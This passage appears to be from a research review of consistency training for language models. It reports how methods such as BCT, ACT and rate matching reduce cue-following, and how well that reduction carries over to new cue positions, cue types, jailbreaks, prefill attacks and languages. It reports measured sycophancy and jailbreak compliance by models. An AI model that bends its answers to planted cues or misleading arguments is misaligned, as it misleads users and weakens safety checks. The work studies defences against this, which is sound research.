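| Llama, BCT | 72% | 46% | −15% | −21% |
| Llama, ACT | 93% | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| Llama, AttCT | 92% | 67% | 7% | 5% |
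| Llama, RMCT | 97% | 92% | 75% | 62% |

When cues came at the end of the prompt, ACT and AttCT removed less than a tenth of their effect on both models. The greater initial strength of late cues doesn't explain this pattern. The original Gemma did follow 88% of harmful cues at the end and 49% at the front, but among cues that the original Llama followed about equally often in early and late positions, ACT removed 82% of the effect before the options and only 17% after them.

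A likely reason is that ACT and AttCT mostly match tokens of the question and its options, which a cue at the end of the prompt can't affect.

Rate matching (RMCT) on Llama is a partial exception, because it kept most of its effect in every position, though it too worked best at the front. Its result on Gemma is weaker than it looks, because that model tends to answer D. Gupta and colleagues recounted, treating every wrong answer as following the cue and excluding questions whose correct answer was the letter the model tends to choose. Gemma's figures for the two late positions then fell to 18% and 10%, while Llama's stayed at 63% and 51%.

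### New types of cue

The first test of this kind was encouraging. Chua and colleagues found that BCT reduced biased reasoning by an average of 37% for types of cue not in the training data, compared with 86% for the trained cue. Later results also show a large gap between trained and untrained types.

Gupta and colleagues tested five untrained types. The table shows Llama's rates of harmful-cue following, with Gemma's average in the last row:

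| Type of cue | Before | BCT | ACT | AttCT | RMCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion (trained) | 56% | 35% | 24% | 27% | 4% |
| Earlier answer planted in the conversation | 75% | 58% | 62% | 64% | 26% |
| Distracting fact about the option | 14% | 6% | 3% | 3% | under 1% |
| Examples with wrong answers | 43% | 36% | 37% | 39% | 25% |
| Argument for the option | 51% | 74% | 42% | 45% | 21% |
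| Square that marks the answer in examples | 28% | 37% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Average of the five untrained types | 42% | 42% | 33% | 35% | 19% |
| The same average for Gemma | 55% | 42% | 48% | 49% | 28% |

ACT removed 57% of the trained cue's effect on Llama but only 23% of the average effect of the other cues. Several changes for individual cues are within the margin of error, including every change for the square except ACT's.

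After BCT, Llama followed arguments much more often, although its average didn't change. Gemma's rate of following arguments also rose, from 74% to 82%. Gautam and colleagues saw a similar rise of 14 points after BCT on conversations in which a user kept rejecting the model's answers. They suggest that such training teaches a model to engage politely with another view, which is a mistake when the view is a misleading argument. That explanation doesn't obviously fit Gupta and colleagues' training data, which contained bare suggestions.

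Training with cues did affect Llama, even though the average was unchanged. The control trained without cues followed untrained cues 55% of the time. Fine-tuning alone apparently made Llama more suggestible, and the cues in BCT's training data offset this. Compared with the control, BCT lowered the average by 12 points on Llama and 15 on Gemma. Comparing the trained model only with the original would have missed this effect.

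### From one threat to another

Gautam and colleagues went further and tested whether training against one failure helps with a completely different one. They took three trained versions of Gemma 3 27B and ran each on four tests:

| Training | Sycophancy ratio | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0–10) | Added compliance under prefill attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
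| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 (disputed) | 0.54 | 0.40 |

The sycophancy ratio is the biased reasoning rate after training divided by the rate before. BCT on jailbreak data cut this ratio from 1.00 to 0.42, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. The same training nearly eliminated frustration but didn't reduce jailbreaks, so learned resistance to jailbreaks is very unlikely to explain the improvements. They could plausibly be a side effect of fine-tuning, and the table includes no control that would rule this out.

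According to this table, BCT on frustration data raised the jailbreak success rate from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues explain that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the right response to a user who rejects an answer but not to one who asks for something dangerous. They think training against one threat helps with another when both call for the same correction, and does harm when they call for opposite ones.

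However, an appendix to the paper gives the same two numbers, 0.49 and 0.87, as the share of harmful requests that the model *refused*, which would mean the training made the model much safer. The two labels are unlikely to both be correct, and the explanation about opposite corrections depends on which label is correct.

The sycophancy column has a similar problem. The value of 0.04 for MLPCT matches the model's raw biased reasoning rate in another table, while its ratio to the untrained model's rate of 0.27 would be about 0.15. If 0.42 is also a raw rate, jailbreak training made sycophancy worse than in the untrained model. The prefill baseline of 0.52 is also uncertain, because Gemma's baseline in the separate prefill experiment was 0.36, though on different prompts.

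Even if the numbers are right, they come from one model, as Gautam and colleagues acknowledge. They also write in their post that they "cherry-picked" the strongest interventions for this test and that the transfer is "not yet well understood".

Another experiment with the frustration-trained model combined a new threat with a change of position. The researchers gave the model biographical facts about five harmful people, either before or after a question, and a judge rated how well aligned its answers were. When the facts came first, BCT raised the average rating from 53 to 63 out of 100, mostly because of one persona. When they came after the question, BCT lowered the rating from 78 to 48. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 68, so about a third of the drop under BCT was unrelated to consistency training.

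### New formats, datasets and languages

Flip-Flop Consistency provides the most direct evidence on changes of template. Hejabi and colleagues trained models on only 5 or 10 templates and tested them on the rest. Agreement and F1 rose on the unseen templates, and the spread across templates fell. The gains were larger when training included more templates. This resembles the result for new wordings of a cue, since the unseen templates were other ways of posing the same task.

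They also trained on one dataset and tested on another, in 80 combinations. Compared with the untrained model, F1 rose in 74 combinations, the spread of F1 fell in 66 and agreement rose in 64. So in at least 10 combinations, F1 rose but agreement did not. Some of the benefit may come from practice at choosing between fixed labels, which ordinary fine-tuning could also provide.

The evaluation of Yan and colleagues' contrastive training, mentioned earlier, comes closest to testing kinds of rewording that were missing from training. According to Hejabi and colleagues, the training data contained only paraphrased instructions, while the test also included typing errors, replaced words, random text at the end of an instruction and paraphrases in other languages. The reported gain is in average accuracy over all these changes, so it doesn't show on which kinds accuracy improved or whether individual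 answers became more consistent.

In cross-language training, the corresponding test leaves a language out of training. A developer could train on English paired with ten other languages, then measure agreement between English and an eleventh. Ideally, the developer would leave out two languages, one the model knows well and one it knows poorly, such as Swahili. If agreement rises only for the first, the model may have learned a general habit of answering alike across languages but lack the knowledge to apply it in Swahili.

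### A general rule or a local filter

These results could mean that training teaches a general rule, such as "answer the question and disregard unsupported suggestions", or that it teaches a narrower filter, which weakens the influence of text that looks like the training cues and appears in a similar place. Both should work on new questions and similar wordings, but only the rule should work wherever the suggestion appears and extend to other unsupported cues.

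ACT and AttCT fit the filter account better. They still worked on new wordings, but they lost nearly all their effect when the cue was at the end of the prompt and transferred weakly to other types of cue. Measurements inside Gemma also support this account. On questions where these methods corrected the answer, the attention heads that read the cue attended to the trained cue about a fifth less than before. On questions where the cue still swayed the answer, their attention fell by 2% or less. This difference disappeared when all six types of cue were pooled. The evidence is only correlational, but it suggests a change specific to the trained cue.

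Rate matching seems to have taught Llama something more like a rule, because the effect transferred across both positions and types. The same seems true of the version of BCT that used no general instructions and computed its loss only on the answer. On Gemma, this version removed 85% of harmful-cue following at the end of the prompt, even though every training cue came first, and it reduced the average for untrained types from 55% to 19%. Training only on early cues can therefore reduce the following of later cues too. But the model also followed correct cues less often, so it may have learned to ignore anything that points to an option.

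Gupta and colleagues take an intermediate view. They think all four methods reduce activity in the cue circuit described earlier, which many types of cue share. That would explain why training on one cue affects others at all, but not why position matters so much, unless late cues reach the circuit by a route that training didn't change.

The cross-threat results can't settle the question while the direction of the most striking result is in doubt. The drop in rating for facts placed after the question would fit a general but badly chosen rule, which is how Gautam and colleagues interpret it. They think the model had learned to respond cooperatively and treated the late facts as an instruction to play a role.

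### What remains untested for ordinary paraphrase

A filter can't make a model consistent across ordinary paraphrases, because they contain no added text to ignore. "Who defeated Spain?" and "Which team beat Spain?" use different verbs, and the model needs the verb to understand the question. To handle a paraphrase it has never seen, the model has to recognise that the two verbs mean the same thing here. How well training transfers between cues is therefore weak evidence of how well it transfers between paraphrases.

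None of the experiments above trains a model with BCT, ACT or rate matching on one kind of paraphrase and tests it on another. They also don't show whether training on cues makes a model less sensitive to rewording, or whether hidden states move closer together for kinds of rewording not seen in training. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues sorted 26 types of rewording into six families, and a developer could leave some of these families out of training to use as tests. For example, the developer could train on changes to vocabulary and word forms, then test on changes to syntax, including some that change the correct answer.
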